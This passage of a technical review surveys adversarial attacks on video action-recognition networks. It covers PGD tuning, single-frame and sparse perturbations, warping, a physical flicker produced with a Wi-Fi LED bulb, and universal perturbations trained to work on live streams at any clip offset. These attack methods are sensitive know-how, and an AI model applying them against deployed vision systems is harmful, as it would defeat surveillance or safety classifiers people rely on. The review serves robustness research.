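The approximation becomes exact only as the perturbation shrinks towards zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their image experiments, but this may not hold for a 3D network at a budget of 8/255. They also found that gradients differed strikingly in size between training and test images, and that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could raise test accuracy but badly damage robustness. Two networks with the same input size and similar accuracy may therefore differ considerably in how vulnerable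 they are.

The attacker can add up the small effects of changing each input value only if they know the sign of each gradient. Without access to the network, they have to estimate the signs from its outputs, which takes more queries when the input has more values.

### How a badly tuned attack makes a network look robust

Kinfu and Vidal tested PGD on a 3D ResNeXt-101, a residual network with 101 layers. They fine-tuned it on UCF101 after pretraining on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos. Its accuracy was 92.3% on unaltered test videos. The attack, with budgets measured on the 0–255 pixel scale, reduced this to about 2%.

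| Budget ε | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |

At the smallest budget tested, 4, the network still labels about 100 of the 3,783 test videos correctly, an attack success rate of about 97%. Nearly quadrupling the budget makes the network mislabel fewer than 30 more videos. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore happens below a budget of 4, but these tests do not show where. Without a defence, this network has almost no resistance to an attacker who knows its parameters and can alter every frame.

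To get results this strong, Kinfu and Vidal had to tune the step size. They plotted the loss under attack for many combinations of step size and number of steps, and found that only a narrow range of step sizes gave the strongest attack. The best value was about 1 for a budget of 4 and about 1.8 for a budget of 8. Over budgets from 1 to 12 they fitted the line

$$\hat\alpha\approx0.2\,(\epsilon+1)$$

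in units of the 0–255 scale. The units matter because of the 1 in the formula. Someone who scales pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and enters ε = 8/255 directly gets a step of about 0.21, more than six times the budget.

Small steps produced a very weak attack. One reason is that twenty steps of 0.1 can change a value by at most 2, which is only a quarter of a budget of 8. With the recommended step of 1.8, the change can reach that limit in five steps, and the remaining steps can correct its direction.

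Steps above the best size also weakened the attack, and the loss became flat once the step was at least twice the budget, ε. A step of 2ε or more moves any perturbation between −ε and ε to or beyond a limit, and the projection returns it to exactly ε or −ε. Larger steps therefore give the same result, and the attack can't use the values in between.

Robust accuracy measures only how many videos a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. If PGD fails on a video, a successful perturbation within the budget may still exist, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A researcher who reuses a poor step size could find that an undefended network keeps much of its accuracy and wrongly credit the architecture. The same mistake can make a useless defence look effective. Kinfu and Vidal criticise an earlier video defence for being tested only against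 weak attacks, and Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a good robustness result may reflect an attack that was not optimised enough.

The fitted line comes from one architecture and one dataset, so it is only a sensible starting point for other 3D networks. Kinfu and Vidal call their tuned attacks optimal, but this can only mean the best of the settings they tried. They also don't report how many steps the attacks behind the accuracy figures took, which anyone repeating the test would need to know. A budget of 12 includes every perturbation that a budget of 4 permits, so a sound attack should never leave accuracy higher at the larger budget, and the results in their table meet this condition.

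### Frame-wise and 3D networks under the same budget

Filters that cover time may make a network easier or harder to fool. Mu and colleagues attacked three kinds of network on 200 UCF101 videos, changing one frame of each 40-frame clip. They applied the same two limits on distortion to all three, one based on a norm and the other on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Neither limit is an l-infinity budget, so the results are not comparable with Kinfu and Vidal's.

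The table gives the share of videos on which each attack succeeded. An earlier attack adds noise to the first frame. Mu and colleagues' attack, DeepSAVA, also shifts pixels slightly and can search for the most damaging frame to alter.

| Network | Noise, first frame | Noise and shifts, first frame | Noise and shifts, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (3D filters) | 11.22% | 48.78% | 99.89% |
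| Inception-v3 (frame by frame) | 41.84% | 65.14% | 77.49% |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.31% | 56.94% | 57.11% |

I3D looks by far the most robust of the three networks when noise is added to the first frame, but it is the easiest to fool when a stronger attack is used on a well-chosen frame. Either test alone would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about the robustness of 3D networks from the other.

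Mu and colleagues suggest that I3D relies heavily on the structure of the whole video and that some frames matter more to it than others. The importance of choosing the right frame supports the second claim. But the three networks also differ in depth, pretraining and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of 3D filters. Plinskiy and colleagues report that attacks on Kinetics-400 at 8/255 succeeded less often on average on two networks with 2D filters (58.41% and 69.21%) than on R(2+1)D (76.92%), but these averages do not isolate that effect either.

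A cleaner test would attack networks that differ only in how many frames their filters cover. Tran and colleagues trained such a set on UCF101 while designing C3D. In their network with filters one frame deep, the convolutions act on each frame separately, although the second and later pooling layers merge neighbouring frames. The network with filters three frames deep has the same pooling layers and almost the same number of parameters. Attacking both with well-tuned PGD at several small budgets would show more directly whether filters that cover several frames affect how easily a network is fooled.

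### What a viewer notices

An image budget limits how far a picture may differ from the original, but a viewer of a video can also notice differences between successive frames. Brightening a pixel by 8 levels in every frame adds no change from one frame to the next. Brightening it by 8 in odd frames and darkening it by 8 in even ones makes it flicker by 16 levels, many times a second. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity, l1 and l2 norms, so the usual budgets allow either both or neither.

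Hwang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people notice distortions that change over time more easily than purely spatial ones. They also ran a viewing test with 15 people. They attacked four Kinetics videos on each of three networks, at four budgets from 2 to 16, altering only one frame per clip. Participants watched the original and altered videos for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen between them, and reported whether they noticed a difference. Participants also compared the original and altered frames as still images, each shown for two seconds.

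The participants spotted the altered stills fairly easily, especially at the larger budgets. They hardly ever noticed the change in the videos, and reported differences less often than when both videos were identical. A single frame lasts only 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, or 40 milliseconds at UCF101's 25. But participants easily detected a flickering attack, which shifts the overall colour of every frame by an amount that varies over time. Its designers had penalised large shifts and rapid changes to try to make the flicker less noticeable.

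The test was small and did not include ordinary PGD on all frames, which alters fine detail instead of the overall colour. How visible such noise is in a moving clip probably depends on how much it varies from frame to frame. The perturbations that Li and colleagues computed for UCF101 were nearly the same in every frame, so they should flicker little. But a fixed pattern may become visible when the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window.

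## How little of a clip has to change?

PGD normally alters every pixel of every frame. An attacker can instead alter only a few frames, or alter all of them in a simple way, such as shifting the overall colour. Researchers restrict attacks in these ways hoping to save computation and make the change harder to notice. A change confined to a few frames may not be harder to notice, though, because it usually has to be larger.

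### A penalty that leaves most frames alone

In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018), Wei, Zhu and colleagues look for the perturbation that minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2-L(F(x+\delta),y)$$

where δ_t is the change to frame t, T the number of frames and L the loss. The sum is called the l2,1 norm, and it adds up the Euclidean length of the change in each frame. There is no fixed budget. The attacker pays for every change, and λ sets the price.

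This penalty tends to leave whole frames unaltered. Suppose the attacker makes a tiny change of length s to an unaltered frame t. The change raises the penalty by λs and the loss by at most s‖g_t‖₂, where g_t is the gradient for that frame, so it is worthwhile only if ‖g_t‖₂ is greater than λ. A squared penalty would rise by only λs², which is negligible for small s, so almost every frame would change a little.

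Wei and colleagues also used a mask that prevents changes to chosen frames, to study how a perturbation spreads from one frame to later ones. They attacked recurrent networks such as the CNN+LSTM, in which changing one frame can affect how the network processes every later frame. Altering a single frame fooled such a network on up to 59.7% of UCF101 videos.

Mu and colleagues later ran this attack on their own CNN+LSTM, also on UCF101. Noise in the first frame fooled it on 53% of videos, and noise in the first four frames fooled it on 91%. Choosing a better frame hardly helped. When they tried a stronger attack on each frame of 100 videos in turn, changing a single frame fooled the network on only 56% of them. The best frame was usually near the start, as one would expect if the LSTM carries the effect of the noise forward to later frames.

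### Ranking frames by their gradients

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, used gradients to choose which frames to alter. They attacked the motion stream of a two-stream network on split 1 of UCF101. This stream takes 11 frames, estimates the optical flow between each pair of neighbours, and passes the ten flow fields to a 152-layer image network. Traditional flow algorithms are hard to differentiate, so they used FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow, and computed gradients through it back to the pixels. Altering one frame usually disturbs two of the ten flow fields, because most frames belong to two pairs.

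They define the saliency of frame t as the average size of its gradient:

$$S_t=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}|g_{thw}|$$

H and W are the height and width of the frame. Up to a constant, this is the first-order rise in the loss when every value in the frame changes by ε in the worst direction. The attacker applies one fast gradient sign step to the most salient frame and moves on to the next frame if the label is still correct. One version uses the original gradients throughout. Another recomputes them after every failure but never alters the same frame twice.

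The table gives the network's accuracy on 11-frame stacks and, in brackets, the average number of frames that successful attacks altered. The budgets appear to be fractions of the pixel range, so 0.005 is about 1.3 levels out of 255 and 0.035 is about 8.9.

| Budget ε | All 11 frames at once | By saliency, original gradients | By saliency, recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.01% | 74.01% | 74.01% |
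| 0.005 | 25.74% | 25.25% (2.44) | 3.80% (2.94) |
| 0.015 | 23.63% | 22.08% (2.23) | 0.78% (2.37) |
| 0.035 | 12.90% | 11.08% (2.75) | 0.08% (2.07) |

(An appendix to the paper gives 0.03% instead of 3.80% for the strongest attack at the smallest budget, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

An attacker who uses the original gradients and reaches the last frame produces exactly the same clip as the all-at-once attack, so this version can never do worse. The much larger gain in the last column comes from recomputing the gradients, which is also PGD's advantage over a single step. Inkawhich and colleagues did not run PGD on all 11 frames, so their results don't show how much less often an attack succeeds when it leaves most frames unchanged.

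Changing one frame was enough in nearly 60% of the successful attacks with original gradients and just over 40% of those with recomputed gradients. Both versions alter the first frame identically, but the percentages differ because the attack with recomputed gradients succeeds on many more stacks. Together with the accuracies, these percentages imply that changing one frame was enough for 40% to 45% of the stacks that the network had labelled correctly.

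In one example, the network labelled a stack as rowing with 99.79% confidence. After the attack changed two frames, the network labelled it as front crawl with 49.58% confidence. The attack also worked on whole videos, which the network classifies by averaging its predictions over all stacks. Accuracy fell from 80.96% to 3.91% at the smallest budget.

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling the motion stream compromises the whole two-stream classifier, but they did not test this. The full classifier averages the motion stream's prediction with that of a colour stream, which may receive a frame the attacker did not change.

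### One frame against a 3D network

The deeper layers of a 3D convolutional network combine all the frames of a clip, so altering one frame can affect the label even though the network has no recurrent state to carry the disturbance forward. Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 4,000 test videos from Kinetics-400 rather than UCF101. They attacked 32-frame versions of I3D and SlowFast, and ir-CSN, a deeper 3D network that splits up its convolutions to save computation. Each attack altered only one frame, using 30 steps of PGD of size ε/30. The table gives the share of videos on which the attack succeeded when it altered the network's most vulnerable frame, with ε in levels out of 255.

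| Network | Frame altered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

These figures may understate the danger because the attack used small steps. It took 30 steps of ε/30, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign. At ε = 8, each step is 0.27 levels, while Kinfu and Vidal found that steps of about 1.8 levels worked best at that budget on their network.

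The first-order argument makes such high rates less surprising. If the gradients are equally large in all 32 frames, changing one frame by 8 levels raises the loss as much as changing every frame by a quarter of a level. Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network lost nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 4 levels in every frame, and a far smaller budget might have been enough. If the gradients differ between frames, an attacker can raise the loss more by choosing the frame where they are largest.

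The choice of frame matters a lot for I3D and SlowFast. I3D's vulnerable frames are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, where its first filters have their strongest weights. SlowFast's are 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. Its fast pathway takes all 32 frames, but its slow pathway takes only every fourth, so only these eight frames enter both. An attacker can find the most vulnerable frame without gradients by adding random noise to each frame in turn and counting the errors. A hundred clips were enough for this.

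Hwang and colleagues conclude that efforts to process time efficiently make networks vulnerable, but their results for ir-CSN complicate this. ir-CSN skips no frames in its first layers, yet all its frames are similarly vulnerable. At ε = 16, the attack succeeds on 75.4% of videos even when it targets the least vulnerable frame. Skipping frames seems to concentrate the weakness in a few frames, while a network that treats all frames evenly may let the attacker choose any of them. But ir-CSN is also three times as deep as the other two networks, which could affect its robustness.

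They also ran the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues on the same networks. It succeeded on 81% of videos for I3D, 72% for SlowFast and 68% for ir-CSN, which is less often than the one-frame attack did at a budget of 4. They attribute the lower rates to the sparse attack's design, which was meant for recurrent networks. However, they don't give its perturbation size, so the two attacks may not have had equal budgets.

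An 81% success rate on I3D is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Mu and colleagues report for the same method. They tested a different version of I3D on UCF101 videos, with different limits on the search. They always put the noise in the first frame, which is not one of the vulnerable frames in Hwang's version of I3D.

### Noise, warping and the choice of frame

Mu and colleagues' own attack, DeepSAVA, also alters as little as one frame, but it moves pixels as well as changing their brightness. They look for a perturbed video x̂ that minimises

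$$\lambda\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat x)\big)-L(F(\hat x),y)$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2ab+C_1}{a^2+b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2q+C_2}{u+v+C_2}$$

Here a and b are the average brightnesses of the two patches, u and v their variances, q their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Identical patches score 1. Mu and colleagues chose this measure because a slight rotation or shift changes an l2 norm a lot, even though people hardly notice it.

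The warping shifts each pixel slightly, and gradient descent adjusts these shifts together with the noise. The attack chooses the frame using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results from frames already tried to decide which to try next. On 100 videos, this search gave the same success rates as trying every frame, and took 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

They tested the parts of the attack separately on UCF101, altering one frame of each 40-frame clip. The only limit in these tests was a maximum of 100 search iterations. In the three-network comparison described earlier, they also limited the distortion, and the figures differ somewhat.

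| Attack | I3D | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, first frame | 10.12% | 42.45% |
| Warping, first frame | 29.99% | 63.91% |
| Noise and warping, first frame | 47.57% | 68.86% |
| Noise and warping, chosen frame | 99.89% | 70.39% |

Choosing the frame adds less than two points for Inception-v3 but 52 for I3D. The table has no row for noise alone in a chosen frame, so it doesn't establish whether I3D's near-total failure requires warping.

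In a second experiment that addresses the question more directly, Mu and colleagues fixed the permitted distortion and allowed up to 500 iterations instead of 100. The table gives the success rates on I3D.

| Limit on distortion | Noise, first frame | Noise and warping, first frame | Noise and warping, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2,1 norm of 0.1 | 60% | 58.22% | 91.25% |
| SSIM of 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.46% |

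Choosing the frame raises the success rate under both distortion limits, by 33 points under the l2,1 limit. Warping raises it from 13% to 66% under the SSIM limit but has no benefit under the l2,1 limit. The value of warping therefore depends on how one measures distortion, and DeepSAVA has an advantage under SSIM because it optimises SSIM directly.

The SSIM limit is ambiguous. Mu and colleagues describe a video's score in one place as a sum over frames and in another as an average over all pixels. If 39 of 40 frames are unaltered and score 1, a minimum average of 0.94 puts no limit on the remaining frame. The poor result for noise under this limit suggests the rule they applied was stricter.

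I3D's dependence on the chosen frame agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding. Hwang and colleagues found vulnerable frames at regular intervals, while Mu and colleagues say only that the best position varied. That could still be consistent with eight or ten good positions per clip.

Warping may have another practical advantage. Mu and colleagues say that compressing the altered frames into a video file can remove added noise, while warping survives, but they give no success rates after compression.

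### One colour shift per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, alter every frame but apply the same colour shift to all the pixels in a frame. This produces a flicker defined by three numbers per frame, one each for red, green and blue. Their version of I3D takes 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so the attacker controls 270 numbers instead of 13.5 million. The main results are for I3D's colour stream on Kinetics-400, and none are for UCF101.

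For N videos, they minimise

$$\lambda\big(\beta_1D_1(\delta)+\beta_2D_2(\delta)\big)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_n+\delta),y_n\big)$$

with the two penalties

$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\Big(\Big\|\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial t}\Big\|_2^2+\Big\|\frac{\partial^2\delta}{\partial t^2}\Big\|_2^2\Big)$$

D₁ penalises the thickness of the flicker, which is the size of the shifts. D₂ penalises its roughness. The first term of D₂ grows with the difference between successive frames, and the second with sudden changes of trend, such as spikes. Unlike the L used so far, the loss ℓ is lower when the attack is more successful. It reaches zero once a wrong class leads the correct one by a set margin, and the penalties can then shrink the flicker. In one run, the label changed at iteration 40 and the flicker became thinner and smoother afterwards.

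When the flicker was computed separately for each video, it fooled I3D on all of the hundreds of videos tested. It shifted pixel values by an average of 1.0% of their range, or about 2.6 levels, and changed by an average of 0.83% between successive frames. It fooled R(2+1)D on 93% of videos, with a larger average shift of 2.4%.

There is a trade-off between thickness and roughness. Pony and colleagues computed two flickers for one difficult video of someone juggling balls. The one computed with only the thickness penalty had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, while the one computed with only the roughness penalty had a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They judged the second less noticeable, even though its shifts were two and a half times as large.

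A universal flicker, computed once for all videos, has to be much stronger. One optimised on about 20,000 videos fooled I3D on 93.0% of 5,000 others, but with an average shift of 15.5%, about 40 levels. A separate flicker for each class worked on 90.2% of videos on average, with an average shift of 13.0%. Another version was moved in time by a random number of frames at each training step, so that it would not have to start at the right frame. It worked on 83.1% of videos, with an average shift of 18.0%.

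Pony and colleagues also tested how much of the universal attack's success comes from strong flicker of any kind. They compared the attack with a copy whose shifts were shuffled across frames and colours, and with a flicker that jumped at random between the attack's largest and smallest values. The table gives success rates on I3D.

| Largest shift allowed | Universal flicker | Shuffled copy | Random jumps |
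|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (13 levels) | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% (26 levels) | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 15% (38 levels) | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51 levels) | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

At the largest limit, I3D misclassifies almost half of the videos under random flicker, so the attack's 93% success rate partly reflects the size of the change. Still, shuffling removes more than half of the attack's effect at every limit. This is evidence that an attacker can exploit I3D's sensitivity to temporal patterns, and a reason to consider shuffling frames as a defence. But the shuffling also mixed up the colours, so frame order may not explain the whole difference.

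Because the flicker has no spatial pattern, a lamp can produce it. Pony and colleagues lit a room with a commercial colour LED bulb controlled over Wi-Fi and filmed a person at 25 frames per second. A lamp can't produce negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half the maximum and varied it above and below that level. They also had to correct for the camera's colour response and keep the flicker smooth enough for the bulb to follow.

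In the first kind of test, they recorded a scene without the attack, computed a flicker for it, and played that flicker in a similar scene where the person's position and clothes were different. I3D's prediction changed from ironing to drawing during the attack and recovered afterwards. Both changes were delayed because the classifier takes 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds, to replace its whole input. In the second kind, they used a universal flicker that required no knowledge of the scene.

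These tests show that the attack can work with a real lamp and camera, which would be very hard for a perturbation of individual pixels. Pony and colleagues present the tests as example videos and give no success rate over many scenes or people, so it is unknown how reliably the attack works in physical settings.

### Are fewer altered frames harder to notice?

If the gradients are equally large in every frame, an attacker who changes only k of a clip's T frames must change each one T/k times as much to get the same first-order rise in the loss. The l2 norm of the whole perturbation is then √(T/k) times as large. For example, changing one frame of 32 by 16 levels has the same first-order effect on the loss as changing all 32 by half a level, but the l2 norm is 5.7 times as large. The l2,1 norm is the same in both cases, so penalising it steers the perturbation towards frames with large gradients,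 but doesn't favour one strong change over 32 faint ones when the gradients are equal.

An average change of half a level is below the smallest step in 8-bit video, but an attacker could approximate it by changing half of the values by one level, which a viewer would probably not notice. For still images, *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* describes a similar trade-off between dense attacks, which make changes too small to see to every pixel, and sparse attacks, which make larger, visible changes to a few.

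In a video, however, the altered frame disappears almost at once. In the viewing test by Hwang and colleagues, people rarely noticed the single altered frame but easily noticed the flickering attack, which alters every frame. For one I3D example at 16 levels, 14 of the 15 participants spotted the change in the still frame, but only one spotted it in the video. Pony and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that altering only a few frames makes an attack easier to notice because the pattern looks unnatural.

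The test favours Hwang and colleagues for people watching at normal speed, but it doesn't establish that the number of altered frames is the reason. The attacks also make different kinds of changes, since the one-frame attack adds fine noise and the flickering attack shifts the colour of the whole picture. The test also stopped at 16 levels, below the 32 to 64 that the universal version of the one-frame attack uses.

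Pony and colleagues also argue that altering only a few frames makes an attack easier for software to detect, because a detector designed for still images can examine each frame separately. The still-image results support this part of their argument, since such a detector has a good chance of finding a change that nearly everyone can see in a paused frame. A spread-out perturbation leaves much less to find in any one frame.

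Claims about the other attacks rest on weaker evidence. Mu and colleagues say that a warped frame looks slightly shaky but that the change is not obvious, and they provide sample videos. Pony and colleagues call the flicker "practically unnoticeable" in their preprint, but unnoticeable only "in some cases" in the published version. They acknowledge that viewers can see the universal flicker in the filmed tests. None of the three groups showed viewers the same kind of noise in one frame, several frames and every frame, using just enough noise each time to change the label. Without that comparison, the number of altered frames is a poor guide to how visible an attack is.

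## Can one perturbation work on any video, from any starting frame?

PGD needs a complete clip, and someone attacking a live camera stream doesn't have one. In a 3D network, the gradient for a frame also depends on later frames, which the camera hasn't yet recorded when the attacker has to pass the frame on. The attacker could delay the stream by 0.64 seconds, the length of a C3D clip, but would then have to run every PGD step on every clip fast enough to keep up with the camera.

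Li and colleagues avoid this by computing a universal perturbation in advance. The attacker stores it and adds it to the frames as they arrive, which takes almost no computation. The perturbation has to work on scenes the attacker has never seen, wherever the classifier's clips begin.

### The clip boundary problem

A live classifier slides a window along the video stream. The frames in each clip depend on the window's length (16 frames for C3D), how far it moves each time, and where it started. An attacker can learn the window's length from the network's weights, but not its starting frame.

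Suppose the attacker repeats a 16-frame perturbation p₁, …, p₁₆ throughout the video. A clip that begins eight frames into a repetition receives p₉, …, p₁₆ followed by p₁, …, p₈. Many classifiers use overlapping clips, so aligning the perturbation with the first clip may not align it with the rest. If the window moves eight frames at a time, every second clip receives the two halves in the wrong order.

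To measure how much a frame's perturbation depends on its position in the clip, Li and colleagues attacked C3D on the UCF101 test videos with the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 16 possible starting frames, then compared the perturbations for the same frame at different positions. The similarity score was the inner product of two perturbations after each was scaled to length 1, so identical perturbations score 1. For a frame in position 5 of one clip and position 9 of another, the average score was only 0.39, although the two clips share 12 of their 16 frames.

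If every value changes by the full budget, a score of 0.39 means that the two perturbations have the same sign at about 70% of the values, compared with 50% for unrelated perturbations. By the first-order argument, using one in place of the other would then produce roughly 39% of the intended rise in the loss, assuming that the signs agree equally often for large and small gradients. But Li and colleagues computed these perturbations for individual clips, so the score doesn't directly measure how a shift affects a universal perturbation.

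They tested that separately. In one clip of someone applying lipstick, their first universal perturbation changed the label at offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 15 frames and failed at the other twelve. (An offset of 15 is nearly aligned, because the perturbation repeats every 16 frames.)

### Training a perturbation that survives the shift

*Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, published version, 2019) describes an attack in which a second neural network, the generator, produces the perturbation. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation through five 3D deconvolution layers, which enlarge an array step by step. A tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 10 limits the change in each pixel value to 10 levels out of 255. The attacker adds the perturbation to training clips, runs them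 through C3D, and adjusts the generator's weights to reduce a loss, while keeping C3D's weights fixed.

The loss has two parts because the attacker wants to hide one class of action and leave the others alone:

$$\lambda\sum_{x\in A}-\log\big[1-Q_y(x+p)\big]+\sum_{x\in B}-\log Q_y(x+p)$$

The set A contains the training clips of the chosen class, and B contains those of all other classes. Q_y is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label y, p is the perturbation, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. If C3D gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a clip from the chosen class adds 2.30 to the loss (with λ = 1), while a clip from another class adds 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, these two amounts swap. The attack succeeds on a clip from the chosen class if C3D gives it any wrong label, so the attack is untargeted in the usual sense, although Li and colleagues call this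 class the target.

The second part of the loss greatly reduces the attack's effect on other classes. With Apply Lipstick as the chosen class and all clips aligned, a universal perturbation trained without it left C3D correct on only 45.2% of clips from the other 100 classes. C3D misclassified Archery as Swing and Biking as Golf Swing, for example. When the perturbation was trained with the second part, C3D stayed correct on 88.03% of those clips, compared with 91.8% when there was no attack. The success rate on Apply Lipstick was about 84% in both cases.

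To deal with the offsets, Li and colleagues add a cyclic shift between the generator and C3D. Write Roll(p, o) for the perturbation after its frames have moved by o places, with frames that drop off one end returning at the other. The new loss is the sum of the old one over all 16 shifts:

$$\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big(\lambda\sum_{x\in A}-\log\big[1-Q_y(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\big]+\sum_{x\in B}-\log Q_y(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\Big)$$

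When the attacker repeats the perturbation along the stream, any 16 consecutive frames form one of the shifts used in training, so training covers every order in which C3D can receive them. Training on clips cut from different points in the video is not enough. Li and colleagues had already trained the unshifted version that way, and it worked on many clips, but only when the perturbation's frames arrived in the right order.

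The last version from Li and colleagues repeats a single image on every frame, so it needs no shifting. It also takes little storage, and they suggest that an attacker could print the image on transparent foil and stick it to the camera lens, though they did not try this.

### Results for one action and two gestures

Li and colleagues tested the perturbations on one class from UCF101 and two from Jester, a dataset of hand gestures. The figures for the unshifted and cyclic versions are averages over all offsets.

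| Chosen class | Perturbation | Chosen class mislabelled | Other classes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply Lipstick (UCF101) | none | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | unshifted | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| | cyclic | 84.00% or 87.52% | 87.52% or 84.00% |
| | repeated image | 87.58% | 83.37% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | none | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | unshifted | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| | cyclic | 85.14% | 81.03% |
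| | repeated image | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | none | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | unshifted | 57.78% | not stated |
| | cyclic | 79.03% | 57.78%, doubtful |
| | repeated image | 70.92% | 54.83% |

For Apply Lipstick, the unshifted perturbation succeeds on 84.49% of clips when aligned, so not knowing the offset lowers its success rate by 16 points on average. The cyclic version recovers nearly all of that loss. The success rate here counts every mislabelled clip, including those C3D got wrong before the attack, so the "none" rows are needed as a baseline.

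The paper gives conflicting figures for the cyclic version. One passage reports 84.00% for Apply Lipstick and 87.52% for the other classes, and a later passage reverses them. The first version fits the surrounding text better, because Li and colleagues write that the cyclic version does slightly worse than the unshifted one on aligned Apply Lipstick clips and slightly better on the other classes. If 84.00% were the figure for the other classes, the cyclic version would do slightly worse on them. A similar error affects the Shaking hand results, where 57.78% appears once as the unshifted version's success rate and once as the cyclic version's accuracy on other gestures.

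Under either reading, the repeated image does about as well as the cyclic perturbation on UCF101, which fits the evidence that C3D recognises most UCF101 actions from appearance. On Jester, the repeated image also does about as well for Sliding hand right, but its success rate is 8 points lower for Shaking hand. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the movements in each class. Jester has a two-finger gesture very similar to Sliding hand right, so the attack can change the label without disturbing the motion much. No other Jester gesture moves like Shaking hand, so the attack has to change what C3D detects over time, and a constant image is poorly suited to that.

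The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from two gestures. For Shaking hand, the repeated image also makes C3D mislabel about 45% of clips from the other gestures, which an operator would surely notice.

The UCF101 result covers only one class, Apply Lipstick. An average UCF101 class has about 37 test videos from seven groups, so the 84% depends on very few original recordings. Apply Lipstick may also be easy to attack, because UCF101 contains a similar class, Apply Eye Makeup, which C3D chose for the clip in the offset test. In slides for their 2019 talk on the paper, Li, Neupane and colleagues say that the repeated image tends to push clips into the most similar class. They report similar results for other UCF101 classes but give no figures, so it is unclear how well the attack works on an action with no similar class.

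The baseline is also uncertain. The published version gives C3D's clean clip accuracy as 91.8% instead of the earlier 96.1%. The new figure is still far above Huang and colleagues' 79%, so the doubt about the downloaded network remains.

### Universal noise from a few parameters

Li and colleagues' generator outputs a separate number for each of a clip's 602,112 values. In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues instead generate a perturbation, which they call U3D, from a formula with only three or five adjustable parameters. The formulas come from computer graphics, where artists use such "procedural noise" to imitate textures like clouds or marble.

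One version starts from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern n(x, y, t), and adds up copies of it at finer and finer scales:

$$N(x,y,t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}n\Big(\frac{2^kx}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^ky}{\lambda_y},\frac{2^kt}{\lambda_t}\Big)$$

The three wavelengths λ set how quickly the pattern changes horizontally, vertically and over time, and K sets the number of finer copies. A sine function then turns N into the final noise, and its adjustable period is the fifth parameter. The other version, known as Gabor noise, adds up many small wave packets and has three parameters.

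The attacker chooses the parameters s with a surrogate network, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,o}\Big[\sum_d\big\|P(h_d(x))-P(h_d(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p_s,o)))\big\|_2\Big]$$

where h_d(x) are the features of video x in layer d, and P is a function that reduces the influence of very large features. The average runs over a set of public videos and all possible time shifts o, so U3D uses the same remedy for misalignment as the cyclic perturbation. (The universal flicker from the previous section also had a version trained with random shifts.) The objective contains no labels. It only asks for a large change in the network's features, in the hope that the label changes with them.

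With so few parameters, the attacker doesn't need gradients. Xie and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves each of a set of candidate settings towards its own best values so far and the best values across all candidates.

The noise was tuned on C3D using 500 videos from HMDB51, a different action dataset. It was then added, with a budget of 8 levels, to UCF101 videos. The table gives the success rates.

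| Perturbation | C3D | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| U3D formulas with random parameters | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| Cyclic perturbation of Li and colleagues | 80.2% | 54.4% |
| U3D, Perlin noise | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| U3D, Gabor noise | 85.4% | 82.9% |

With random parameters, U3D achieves about half the success rate of tuned U3D, while ordinary random noise hardly works. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from the smooth, patterned character of the noise. The comparison with the cyclic perturbation is less clear. The cyclic perturbation's original loss protects 100 of UCF101's 101 classes, so Xie and colleagues presumably changed it to reach 80.2% over the whole dataset, but they don't describe the change.

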